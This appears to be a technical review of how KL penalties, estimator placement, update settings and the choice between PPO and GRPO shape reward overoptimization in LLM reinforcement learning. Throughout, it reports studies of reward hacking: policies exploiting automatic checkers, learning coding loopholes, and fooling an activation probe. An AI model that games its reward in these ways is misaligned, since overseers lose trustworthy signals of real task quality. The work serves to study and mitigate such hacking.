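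*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO and much newer models. The gold standard was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and the proxies were fine-tuned Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters that graded answers from 0 to 9. When the proxies graded without reasoning first, the policies showed the familiar pattern of rising proxy scores and falling gold scores. KL weights between 0.001 and 0.1 all led to similar reward hacking, which Liu and colleagues consider consistent with Gao and colleagues' findings.

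The agreement is weaker than it seems. If the penalty acts like early stopping, a large enough λ should stop a run before gold reward falls. None of these weights did so. The reason may be that 0.1 is still a weak penalty in this set-up, where GRPO standardizes the rewards, or that the penalty does not act like early stopping under GRPO. The KL distance at which each run leveled off, if it did, would help distinguish these explanations.

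Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, explain that a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves without accounting for where the proxy is accurate. They sorted the answers from their training runs by whether every token was plausible given the proxy's training data. When they paired these answers with the initial model's answers, the proxy scored the better one higher 75.9% of the time if all tokens were plausible, but only 58.1% of the time if some were not. A KL penalty discourages a move toward good answers that the proxy scores accurately as much as an equally large move toward answers that it scores less accurately. In their runs with several KL coefficients, gold reward rose consistently only near the starting policy.

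In a small experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising the KL weight to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, averaged over 10 seeds. The automatic checker accepted both correct answers and answers that merely exploited it. The reweighting formula explains the drop. The checker gives every accepted answer the same reward, so the penalized solution keeps the reference policy's mix of correct answers and exploits. Without the penalty, training had moved to a better mix. In other cases it may move to a worse one, and then the penalty helps. Training dynamics can thus move a run away from the path of exact solutions, toward either a better or a worse mix.

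Researchers also vary λ to trace a whole curve. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plotted each run's final reward-model score against its final KL distance for different values of λ. This gives one point per run, whereas the team's curve has many checkpoints from each run. The two kinds of points lie on the same gold curve only if the penalty is equivalent to early stopping, so the team should check this before pooling them. In Gao and colleagues' results, the two kinds of points would lie on different proxy curves.

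### The same λ in different code

The effect of a given λ, such as 0.05, depends on the scale of the proxy reward, because the solution depends only on r/λ. Multiplying all proxy scores by three has the same effect as dividing λ by three. It is therefore better to compare runs by the ratio of λ to the standard deviation of the proxy reward over the reference policy's answers. In the Gaussian example, this ratio alone determines the KL distance.

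The notation varies as well. Most papers write the coefficient as β, but *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* writes it as τ. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses 1/β as the weight, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that training often adjusts the coefficient to hold KL distance near a target. In such a run, the initial λ is a poor guide to the later penalty, so the team needs the logged values.

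Two choices in the code have larger effects, namely how it estimates the KL distance and where it puts the estimate. Computing the exact distance would require a sum over all possible answers, so training code uses the sampled tokens. For each token let ρ = π_ref/π_θ, the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. The two common estimators are

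K1 = −log ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

K1 and K3 both give the right KL divergence on average. Suppose the current policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability, while the reference policy gives them 25% and 75%. K1 is 0.693 for the first token and −0.405 for the second. K3 is 0.193 for the first and 0.095 for the second. Both average 0.144, the true KL divergence. But K3 is never negative and varies less from token to token, which is why many developers prefer it.

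The code can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, as PPO usually does, or add it to the loss, as GRPO does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward version in which each token gets its own KL penalty and the reward model's score is added at the end of the answer. The training code then treats the penalty as a fixed number, like any other reward. When the estimate is in the loss, the code differentiates it.

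These two placements produce different gradients. The average of an estimate K over sampled answers depends on θ in two ways, because θ changes the value of K for a given answer and also changes which answers the policy samples. The full gradient therefore has two terms:

∇E[K] = E[∇K] + E[K ∇log π_θ(y|x)].

Putting K in the loss gives only the first term, and putting it in the reward gives only the second, so an estimator that is correct on average can still push the policy in the wrong direction.

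Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out the gradients for all four combinations and then trained models with each. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition problems from the MATH dataset, using RLOO with KL weights from 0.05 to 1. Training was on-policy, meaning every update used answers from the current policy.

| Estimator and placement | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
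| --- | --- | --- |
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No, it averages zero | Unstable at several weights |
| K3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every weight |
| K3 in the loss | No | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss applies no penalty on average. Its gradient is ∇log π_θ, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so it adds only noise. Training with this loss and λ = 0.1 is therefore in effect training without a KL penalty.

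Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward produced better models than K3 in the loss. For Qwen at a weight of 0.05, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gain was larger on mathematics (16%) than on the science questions (under 4%). Putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient for either K1 or K3. In another experiment with Qwen on MATH, every configuration with a correct gradient beat K3 in the loss.

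Large runs often generate answers with a slightly outdated policy to save time, and then none of the four versions of the penalty has the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues tested this on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and on MATH. Training stayed stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but became unstable with either of the other two versions or with no penalty. So the team may need a nonzero λ in a large asynchronous run even if the penalty seems unnecessary in small on-policy runs.

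All of these experiments computed rewards by checking answers automatically, not with a learned proxy. They therefore show which penalties work well in training, but not whether the choice of KL estimator changes the proxy–gold curve.

### What K3 in the loss optimizes

There is a theoretical reason to think that it could. With K3 in the loss, training follows the gradient of a different divergence. To derive this, take one token position with a fixed context. Since ρ = π_ref/π_θ, its gradient is ∇ρ = −ρ ∇log π_θ, and so

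∇K3 = ∇ρ − ∇log ρ = −ρ ∇log π_θ + ∇log π_θ.

On-policy, the tokens come from π_θ, and the last term averages to zero. In the average of the first term, π_θ cancels:

−Σ π_θ (π_ref/π_θ) ∇log π_θ = −Σ π_ref ∇log π_θ = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ).

The usual penalty is the reverse KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). Putting K3 in the loss instead gives the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), for each token, in contexts sampled from the current policy. This gradient ignores how changing one token affects later contexts, so for whole answers it is not exactly the gradient of the forward KL either.

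The swapped penalty has a different solution. For a single choice among answers, setting the derivative of E_π[r] − λ KL(π_ref ‖ π) to zero gives

π(y) = λ π_ref(y) / (μ − r(y)),

where μ is a constant, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential weights have disappeared, and changing λ now moves the policy along another path.

In a simple example, the reference policy gives probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% to three answers with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Under the usual penalty with λ = 1, the optimal policy gives them 74%, 20% and 6.1%, at a KL distance of 0.12 nats. The swapped penalty reaches the same distance at a λ of about 1.9, with 78%, 14% and 8.3%, so it puts more weight on the rare answer with the top score. If that answer is an exploit with a gold reward of −1, while the other two have gold rewards equal to their proxy rewards, the reference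 policy has an average gold reward of 0.08. With the same proxy, reference policy and KL distance, training with the usual penalty raises this average to 0.14, while training with the swapped penalty lowers it to 0.06.

Real policies choose among far more answers, and the difference could be much smaller or go the other way. Still, two runs with the same λ can follow different gold curves if they use different forms of the penalty. If the team moves from PPO with K1 in the reward to GRPO with K3 in the loss, it changes both the algorithm and the penalty. Two small runs with the same algorithm, one for each form of the penalty, would show how much the penalty alone shifts gold reward at equal KL distance.

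## Changing the learning rate, batch size and other update settings

The learning rate and batch size could change the reward curve as well as the speed of training. Training estimates each gradient from a limited number of answers, and errors in these estimates increase the KL distance without, on average, increasing the reward. Both settings affect how much of this extra distance builds up. If training followed the path of exact solutions, they would change only how soon it reached each point.

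### A toy model of gradient noise

A simple model illustrates the effect, although no real run meets its assumptions. Suppose training uses plain gradient descent and the average gradient g stays constant. Each update uses B answers, so the estimated gradient equals g plus independent noise with total variance V/B, where V is the variance for a single answer. For small moves away from the reference policy, KL distance is quadratic in the parameter change, and we can choose units in which it equals the squared length of that change.

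After T updates with learning rate η, the average gradient has moved the policy by s = ηT|g|, its progress. The noise moves it in a new random direction at each update, and the squared lengths of these steps add up to η²TV/B on average. Replacing ηT with s/|g| gives

KL = s² + c(η/B)s, where c = V/|g|.

With c·η/B = 1, a run at s = 3 has a KL distance of 12 nats instead of 9. Either halving the batch size or doubling the learning rate raises it to 15 nats at the same s.

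If proxy reward grows in proportion to s, the run with the smaller batch has a worse curve. At 12 nats it has only reached s = 2.6, so its proxy gain is 13% lower. Doubling the learning rate lowers the proxy gain at 12 nats by the same amount, but it also halves the number of updates needed to reach a given s.

Suppose further that gold reward also depends only on s and, without noise, follows the earlier curve with α = 1.0 and β = 0.40. The peak then has the same height at every noise level, but it moves from 20 nats without noise to about 25 nats at c·η/B = 1 and 29 nats at c·η/B = 2. A two-coefficient curve with the same peak as the c·η/B = 1 case has α = 0.94 and β = 0.36. This β is 10% lower even though the proxy is the same, so a team that compared only β would conclude that the noisier recipe overoptimizes less.

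There is some reason to doubt this assumption. A KL penalty pulls the policy back in every direction, including the random ones. In the toy model, a penalized run settles at s = |g|/(2λ), where the penalty removes noise as fast as new updates add it. Its noise term is then ηV/(4λB), half the c(η/B)s of an unpenalized run with the same progress, and its KL distance at s = 3 is 10.5 nats instead of 12. Both rewards should therefore be higher at equal KL distance. But in the penalized runs of Gao and colleagues, only the proxy reward was higher. A recipe that wastes less KL distance may not gain any gold reward from it.

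The model also suggests a check that requires no gold labels. Since s grows in proportion to the number of updates, KL distance grows linearly with updates while noise dominates and quadratically once progress does. KL distance grew roughly quadratically in the unpenalized PPO runs of Gao and colleagues, which used a batch size of 256, and this suggests that noise contributed little. If the growth is closer to linear under a new training setup, noise may account for more of the KL distance, although a KL penalty or a shrinking gradient could have the same effect.

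### Adam and the square-root rule

Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. When noise dominates the gradient, this size is proportional to 1/√B. A larger batch then lengthens the part of each step that follows the average gradient but doesn't change the length of the noisy part. With these steps, the same derivation gives a noise term proportional to η/√B instead of η/B. In the example, halving the batch size would raise KL distance from 12 to 13.2 nats instead of 15.

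This rule is still approximate. In very large batches, noise no longer dominates the gradient, so Adam's divisor stops shrinking and the scaling changes again. Adam also averages gradients over successive updates, and the average gradient in a real run changes as the policy learns.

While the rule holds, multiplying the learning rate by √2 whenever the batch doubles keeps both the noise term and the progress per answer the same. Li, Wang and colleagues at Tencent tested this in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). They used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math problems, with 8 answers per problem and between 64 and 4,096 problems per batch. For batches of 64 to 1,024 problems, accuracy on competition questions followed nearly the same curve when plotted against the number of answers used in training. The runs with 2,048 and 4,096 problems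 departed from that curve. The size of the gradient fell roughly as 1/√B up to 1,024 problems and more slowly at the largest batches, which fits the explanation that noise was no longer dominant.

When Li and colleagues doubled the batch from 128 to 256 problems without changing the learning rate, the run needed 67% more answers to reach the same accuracy. Scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size is therefore a sensible starting point for a team that has to change the batch size. This does not guarantee the same proxy–gold curve, because the experiment measured accuracy, and two policies with the same accuracy can be at different KL distances.

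"Batch size" can refer to either the number of answers sampled before training on them or the number used for each update, so a recipe should list both. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that sampling more prompts at a time made PPO faster but somewhat reduced performance, and that using larger batches for each update recovered most of the lost performance.

The effect of batch size also depends on the algorithm. In the math experiments of *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), the best PPO variant scored 1.9 to 2.7 points higher than GRPO with batches of 4 and 16, but GRPO matched or beat every PPO variant with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. This may be because PPO's value function reduces noise in the advantages, which helps most when few answers are available. If the team switches from PPO to GRPO and enlarges the batch at the same time, it will not know which change affected its curve.

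### Epochs, group size and temperature

Several passes over one batch repeat the same sampling error. In the toy model, E epochs push the policy E times in the same wrong direction, and the noise term becomes c(Eη/B)s. A second epoch then adds as much KL distance as halving the batch. In real PPO, the gradient changes between passes and clipping limits the later passes, so the increase could be smaller. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that several epochs per batch destabilized training, and used a single epoch.

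The clipping range affects training only when the policy differs from the one that sampled the answers. If each batch of fresh answers is used for a single update, every probability ratio equals one and nothing is clipped. Changing from four epochs to one, with one update per epoch, therefore also disables clipping, even if the configuration file still lists a range of 0.2.

In GRPO, the number of answers used in an update is the number of prompts times the group size, G. Li and colleagues compared 128 prompts with 8 answers each against 64 prompts with 16 answers each, then repeated the comparison with twice as many prompts. Accuracy and gradient size were similar within each pair. This is plausible because the baseline improves little beyond 8 answers. If the baseline is the average reward of the other answers in the group, its error increases the variance of each advantage by a fraction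 1/(G − 1), which is 33% for 4 answers, 14% for 8 and 7% for 16.

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, found that sampling more answers per prompt made training steadier and improved accuracy for GRPO and its variant DAPO. If the number of prompts stayed the same, this also made the batches larger, which could explain the gain. The PPO runs in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), with 8,192 answers per batch, were also more accurate with 4 or 8 answers per prompt than with one.

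A low sampling temperature produces fewer unusual answers, so training has less chance to find rare ones, both good answers and exploits. Temperature can also distort the measured KL distance. Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, while the reference policy gives them 50% each. The KL distance is 0.19 nats. If the training code samples at a temperature of 0.7 but computes the log-ratios from the original probabilities, the measured KL distance averages 0.30 nats. Comparing recipes requires measuring KL distance at the same temperature for each, with samples and log-probabilities from the same distribution.

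### Apple's sweep of PPO and GRPO settings

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple varied most of these settings in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026). They trained the chat model Zephyr-7B for safety on BeaverTails, a set of prompts that tend to draw harmful answers, and trained the smaller Pythia-1B to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Each reward model was about as large as its policy. For every run, they recorded the maximum gain in reward over the reference policy within a fixed range of KL distance.

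| | BeaverTails | TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | Zephyr-7B | Pythia-1B |
| KL range (nats) | 0–9.14 | 0–7.96 |
| Maximum gain, PPO | 0.918–2.084 (13 runs) | 0.011–0.214 (15 runs) |
| Maximum gain, GRPO | 1.886–2.117 (13 runs) | 0.175–0.282 (15 runs) |

For comparison, the best achievable gains over these ranges were 2.764 and 0.387. The PPO results vary more than the GRPO results, but this does not show that PPO is more sensitive to its settings, because the sweep did not vary the same settings by the same amounts for both algorithms. On BeaverTails, for example, the GRPO learning rates ranged from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ with a batch size of 256, while PPO used 10⁻⁶ or 3 × 10⁻⁶ with a batch size of 32.

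Some of the PPO runs differ in only one listed setting:

| Task | Change | Settings held fixed | Maximum gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | λ 0.05, temperature 1.0, 1 epoch | 1.908 to 0.918 |
| BeaverTails | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | λ 0.02, temperature 0.7, 2 epochs | 1.698 to 1.411 |
| BeaverTails | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | λ 0.01, temperature 0.7, 2 epochs | 1.544 to 1.810 |
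| TL;DR | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | λ 0.007, temperature 0.7, 4 epochs, batch 64 | 0.212 to 0.163 |
| BeaverTails | 1 epoch to 2 | λ 0.02, learning rate 10⁻⁶, temperature 0.7 | 2.084 to 1.698 |
| BeaverTails | 1 epoch to 2 | λ 0.05, learning rate 10⁻⁶, temperature 1.0 | 1.908 to 1.924 |
| TL;DR | Batch size 64 to 128 | λ 0.007, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶, temperature 0.7, 4 epochs | 0.163 to 0.167 |
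| BeaverTails | Temperature 0.7 to 0.5 | λ 0.02, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶, 2 epochs | 1.411 to 1.809 |
| TL;DR | Temperature 0.7 to 0.3 | λ 0.007, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶, 4 epochs, batch 64 | 0.163 to 0.131 |

Tripling the learning rate cut the gain by more than half in the first row, which seems to strongly support the noise explanation, but it increased the gain when λ was 0.01, which the toy model does not explain. A second epoch lowered the gain in one comparison and made almost no difference in another. Doubling the batch size had almost no effect, and lowering the temperature helped on one task and hurt on the other.

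One such comparison proves little, because runs with identical listed settings can gain different amounts. Two GRPO runs on BeaverTails with the same listed settings (λ of 0.01, learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, batch size of 256, 16 answers per prompt) gained 2.104 and 1.909. That gap is 84% of the range across all 13 GRPO runs on the task. On TL;DR, five GRPO runs with identical listed settings gained between 0.249 and 0.277. Their standard deviation is about 0.011, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.016, and a gap of 0.03 could be chance. Changing the GRPO learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ on the same task changed the gain by only 0.004.

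Identical PPO runs are rarer. One pair on TL;DR gained 0.147 and 0.157, but there are none on BeaverTails, where the largest effects appear. Three PPO runs on BeaverTails differ only in λ, and they gained 1.810 at 0.01, 1.411 at 0.02 and 1.809 at 0.05. The lower gain at 0.02 may be due to chance. If so, PPO runs on this task can differ by 0.4 without any change in settings, and the only BeaverTails comparison in the table with a clearly larger difference is the first learning-rate comparison.

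Patterns across several runs are more convincing than comparisons between two runs. All three PPO runs on TL;DR with λ at 0.005 or below gained less than 0.03, while the other 12 gained at least 0.11. Among the GRPO runs on TL;DR with 8 answers per prompt and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the gain rose from 0.225 at a λ of 0.0001 to 0.282 at 0.07, with one small drop in between.

The maximum gain also mixes the three effects that the team needs to separate. Four of the five GRPO runs on BeaverTails at the lowest learning rate gained about 1.9, and every run at a higher rate gained more than 2.0. The low-rate runs may have had a worse curve, or they may have stopped before the end of the KL range. Monteiro Paes and colleagues mention that some runs leveled off before 9.14 nats. The maximum also favors runs with erratic scores, since a single lucky checkpoint can raise it. The two highest PPO gains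 on TL;DR, 0.214 and 0.212, come from runs that Monteiro Paes and colleagues considered too noisy to include in their main comparison.

A more serious limit for the team is that the sweep measured only proxy reward, the score from the reward model that the runs were optimizing, and not gold reward. A lower learning rate could raise only the proxy reward at a given KL distance, as the KL penalty did, or it could raise both rewards. The sweep suggests that update settings can greatly change how much proxy reward a run gets per nat of KL, but it provides no evidence about where gold reward peaks.

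### Learning rate and real task performance

No published sweep of learning rate or batch size appears to measure gold reward against KL distance. Experiments with a gold reward model usually vary λ instead. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tracks KL distance every 50 steps but lists a single policy learning rate, 10⁻⁶, for all four models. Two papers from 2026 come closer to what the team needs, because they varied the learning rate and measured what the policy actually did on its tasks, although only against training steps.

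Kim, In and colleagues (2026) used GRPO in *PAIR* to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on tasks that require several tool calls. Their proxy was a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the policy's internal activations whether a step is correct. They trained the probe before reinforcement learning and then kept it fixed. They report that with learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, the proxy reward saturated near its limits of 0 and 1 within 100 steps, and task success dropped sharply. When all answers in a group have nearly the same reward, GRPO's advantages are close to zero and provide almost no training signal.

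At the chosen rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, the policy changed too slowly to learn to fool the probe within 500 steps. If this explanation is right, the learning rate mainly changed the speed, and a longer run might have saturated too. Without KL distances, it is impossible to check whether the fast and slow runs followed the same curve.

The evidence for harm at 10⁻⁶ is weaker than it appears in the list, and much weaker than at the higher rates. In a separate analysis, Kim and colleagues report saturation only at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and above, and say that 10⁻⁶ only lowered peak task success, from 0.208 to 0.192. That difference is less than one of the 53 tasks they scored, and their main result on the same benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.042 across seeds.

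They also did nine runs with different settings. Task success never peaked at the final checkpoint, and in three runs it peaked at step 50, the first checkpoint saved. This could be overoptimization or just the fluctuation expected among ten checkpoints.

A probe is also an unusual proxy because it scores the activations of the model being trained, so an update could raise the score without changing the text of the answers. An ordinary reward model scores only the text and may tolerate a higher learning rate.

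In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on coding problems with loopholes, in 325 runs that covered 33 recipes. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of a run's sampled answers exploited a loophole. Among runs that started from the same policy, differences in learning rate, number of answers per prompt and problem order led to markedly different onsets. A policy that hacked more often before training did not always reach the onset sooner.

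The onset came earlier with more answers per prompt. GRPO's standardization would produce this effect. If one answer in a group of G earns a reward of 1 through an exploit and the others earn 0, its advantage is √(G − 1), or 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. A larger group is also more likely to contain a rare exploit, but each answer has a smaller share in the group's average, and these two effects roughly cancel. For a fixed number of prompts, the average push toward a rare exploit therefore grows as √(G − 1), which roughly doubles between 16 and 64 answers. Group size thus changes the average direction of training as well as the noise, so it could change the gold curve even if KL distance grew at the same pace.

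Changing the learning rate might make the onset earlier only because it speeds up the run. Deng and colleagues' simulator gives this explanation some support. They fitted it to a few reference runs, with the learning-rate schedule as an input, and it captured the shift in onset at learning rates not used in the fit. If those learning rates had led to entirely different behavior, the same fitted dynamics would probably not have described it.

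The clearest evidence of how much onset varies by chance comes from training the 4-billion-parameter model ten times with each of eight recipes. Using the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five gave an average error of 23.5%, even though all ten runs used the same recipe. A 20% shift in onset after a change of learning rate could therefore be chance, even with five runs at each learning rate.

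## Changing the algorithm

Moving from PPO to GRPO changes several parts of the update at once. Some of these changes affect only the noise in training, but others change the policy that training converges to, so the α and β from PPO can be wrong even for a run without noise. The update equations show which changes have which effect, but few experiments measure gold reward across algorithms, and the clearest ones compare methods that differ far more than PPO and GRPO do.

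| Part of the update | RLOO | PPO | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Average reward of the prompt's other answers | Learned value function, one prediction per token | Average reward of the whole group |
| Reward scaling | None | Often the standard deviation across the batch | Standard deviation within the prompt's group |
| Division by answer length | No | Not in the formula | Yes |
| Clipping | No | Yes | Yes |
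| Updates per batch | Usually one | Usually several | One or more |
| KL penalty | In the reward | In the reward | In the loss |

Code often departs from these usual versions. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided the loss by answer length. A recipe that lists only "PPO" is therefore incomplete, and the team can confirm which loss it uses only by reading the loss function in its own code.

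### Baselines

A baseline b that doesn't depend on the answer has no effect on the average gradient. It contributes b times the average of ∇log π over the policy's own answers, which is

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to one. RLOO's baseline meets this condition, since it uses only the other answers to the prompt. It reduces noise and changes nothing else.

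GRPO's group average includes the answer itself, but this makes little difference. With G answers in the group,

rᵢ − mean of all = ((G − 1)/G) · (rᵢ − mean of the others).

Before any further scaling, GRPO's advantage is RLOO's advantage times a constant, as Liu, Chen and colleagues point out. The constant is 0.75 for 4 answers and 0.94 for 16. If the KL penalty is in the reward, the constant acts like a slightly lower learning rate. If the penalty is in the loss, the constant shrinks the reward but not the penalty, so using 4 answers has the same effect as raising λ by a third.

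PPO's value function is a pure baseline only if the GAE parameter is 1. At the common value of 0.95, the weight with which the final reward directly reaches earlier tokens falls by 5% per token. A token 20 places before the end gets 36% of the reward directly, and one 100 places before gets 0.6%. The rest of the learning signal comes from the value function's predictions. The average gradient is still right if these predictions are accurate, but if they consistently overrate some kinds of partial answers, PPO can converge to a different policy than RLOO, even with the same proxy and λ.

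### Clipping and old samples

The policy-gradient formula requires answers from the current policy. Training is off-policy when the answers come from an older version of the policy. This happens when PPO or GRPO makes several updates on one batch, or when a large run generates answers in parallel with training.

PPO and GRPO correct for this by weighting each token with the ratio of its new to its old probability. This accounts for the choice of that token but not for the text before it, which also came from the old policy. A full correction would also multiply by the ratios of all earlier tokens, but such products are very noisy. If 200 tokens each have a ratio of 1.01, the product is 7.3. Both algorithms leave out the earlier ratios, which avoids this noise but introduces some bias.

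Clipping limits the bias without strictly limiting how far the policy can move. Lian explains that once a token's ratio passes the limit, the clipped objective is flat, so nothing pulls the ratio back. Updates on other tokens can still push it further, because all tokens share the same parameters. If 20% per batch were a hard limit, a token with a probability of one in a million would need at least 72 batches to reach 50%. The probability can rise faster in real runs, but clipping probably still slows the rise of rare answers, including both good answers and exploits.

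Basic RLOO has no importance-sampling ratio, so when it trains on old samples, it keeps pushing down the probability of a low-scoring answer at full strength even after the policy has almost stopped giving it. With the ratio, the push weakens as the answer becomes rarer.

Neither clipping nor moderate staleness changes the policy that a penalized run converges to. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) looks for stationary policies, which remain optimal when the old and new policies are the same. All ratios then equal one, so clipping has no effect. But a proxy–gold curve records the whole training path, and the unpenalized PPO runs that produced the original curves kept moving away from the reference policy. Off-policy training could therefore still change the curve.

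It can also distort the horizontal axis. Suppose the reference policy gives two tokens 50% each, the old policy gives them 70% and 30%, and the current policy gives them 80% and 20%. The current policy's KL distance from the reference is 0.19 nats, but averaging its log-ratios over the old policy's samples gives 0.05 nats. The team should measure KL distance on fresh answers from each checkpoint, regardless of which answers were used in training.

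GRPO's penalty has the same weakness, because its average equals the KL distance only on fresh samples. Vojnovic and Yun show that multiplying the penalty by the ratio of new to old probability before differentiating gives the exact KL penalty on old samples too. They treat each answer as a single choice, so for long texts the correction is again a noisy product or an approximation.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

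Many PPO implementations divide all advantages in a batch by their standard deviation. Because PPO's reward includes the KL penalty, this rescales the reward and the penalty by the same factor and does not change the solution. GRPO's division does not apply to the penalty, so it changes the balance between reward and penalty by a different amount for each prompt.

To see how much, suppose the proxy rewards of the reference policy's answers are normally distributed, with a standard deviation s of 0.2 on one prompt and 2 on another. Suppose also that λ = 1, the KL penalty is exact and the groups are very large. Without the division, the earlier Gaussian example gives a KL distance of s²/(2λ²) and a proxy gain of s²/λ. With the division, the standardized reward has a standard deviation of 1 on both prompts.

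| | Prompt with s = 0.2 | Prompt with s = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL distance without division | 0.02 | 2 |
| KL distance with division | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Proxy gain without division | 0.04 | 4 |
| Proxy gain with division | 0.2 | 2 |

GRPO thus moves the policy much further on the prompt where the proxy rewards for different answers are similar, and less far on the other. Vojnovic and Yun describe the division as an effective penalty of λs instead of λ, with s measured under the current policy. Here the effective penalty is 0.2 on the first prompt and 2 on the second.

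For a fair comparison, both versions should have the same average KL distance. Without the division, λ = 1.42 gives an average of 0.5 nats and an average proxy gain of 1.42. With the division, the gain at 0.5 nats is 1.10, or 23% less. In general, the division multiplies the gain at a given average distance by the ratio of the mean of s to its root mean square, so it reduces the gain unless all prompts have the same spread.

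The loss in gold reward can be larger than this. Suppose the proxy has independent errors with a variance of 0.03 on both prompts. Then only a quarter of the proxy gain on the low-spread prompt is real, compared with 99% on the other. At 0.5 nats, the average gold gain is 1.40 without the division and 1.02 with it, a loss of 27%.

Exploits are the greater danger. If an answer scores one point above the average, the solution without the division multiplies its odds against an average answer by 2.7 on either prompt. With the division, it multiplies them by 148 on the low-spread prompt and by 1.6 on the other. The division therefore gives a proxy error of a fixed size the most influence on prompts where the other answers' scores are close together.

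The division corrects the scale if the proxy's scores are compressed for some kinds of prompts, so that a gap of 0.2 reflects a real difference in quality. But if the proxy was trained on comparisons, the size of the gap should indicate how likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 0.2 means a 55% chance, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Without evidence that the proxy is miscalibrated between prompts, treating both gaps alike discards this information.

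### Small gaps and concentrated policies

The Gaussian example understates the effect in one respect. Reweighting a normal distribution shifts it without narrowing it, so the standard deviation s stays constant during training. On most prompts, the policy will eventually concentrate on a few answers, which shrinks s and therefore the effective penalty.

Vojnovic and Yun solve a case with only two possible answers. Let p be the reference policy's probability of the answer with the higher reward, and π its probability after training. For large groups and GRPO's own penalty, training comes to rest where

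λ(π − p) = √(π(1 − π)).

This equation does not contain the rewards, so a reward gap of 0.001 between the two answers leads to the same policy as a gap of 10. The solution is at least 1/(1 + λ²), however small p is. With λ = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in Hugging Face's TRL training library, the higher-scoring answer gets at least 99.8% of the probability.

Suppose the reference policy gives an answer once in a million times, and that answer scores 0.1 higher than the alternative. At λ = 0.04, the usual solution without the division multiplies the answer's odds by 12, which raises its probability to only about one in 82,000. Under GRPO, the policy ends up always giving that answer, at a KL distance of about 13.8 nats for that prompt.

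A real run would probably end before this happened, because training can only reinforce answers that have been sampled. With 64 answers per prompt, a one-in-a-million answer appears in about one of every 15,600 groups. The result is more relevant to answers with a probability of 1%, which appear in almost half of all groups. Real prompts also have far more than two possible answers.

Switching GRPO to the exact KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. If the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty weight λ is below about 1.5, the penalty never balances the standardized reward, and the probability of the higher-scoring answer goes to 100%. For large enough λ, Vojnovic and Yun find two solutions, so the end of a run may depend on its history. They recover the usual form of solution only when they use the exact KL penalty and also stop dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

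GRPO's objective also depends on group size. In a group of two, the standardized advantages are always +1 and −1, however large the reward difference, so GRPO maximizes the probability of beating an answer from the current policy. In the two-answer case with λ = 0.04, the lower limit on the probability of the better-scoring answer is 96% with groups of two and 99.8% with very large groups.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

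Most analyses of the division come from reasoning tasks, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In a group with a fraction q of correct answers, s = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO's update is s times the difference between the average gradient of the correct answers and that of the wrong ones, and without the division it is s² times that difference. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) builds on this identity to relate GRPO to Dr. GRPO and to DAPO, which discards the groups in which s is zero.

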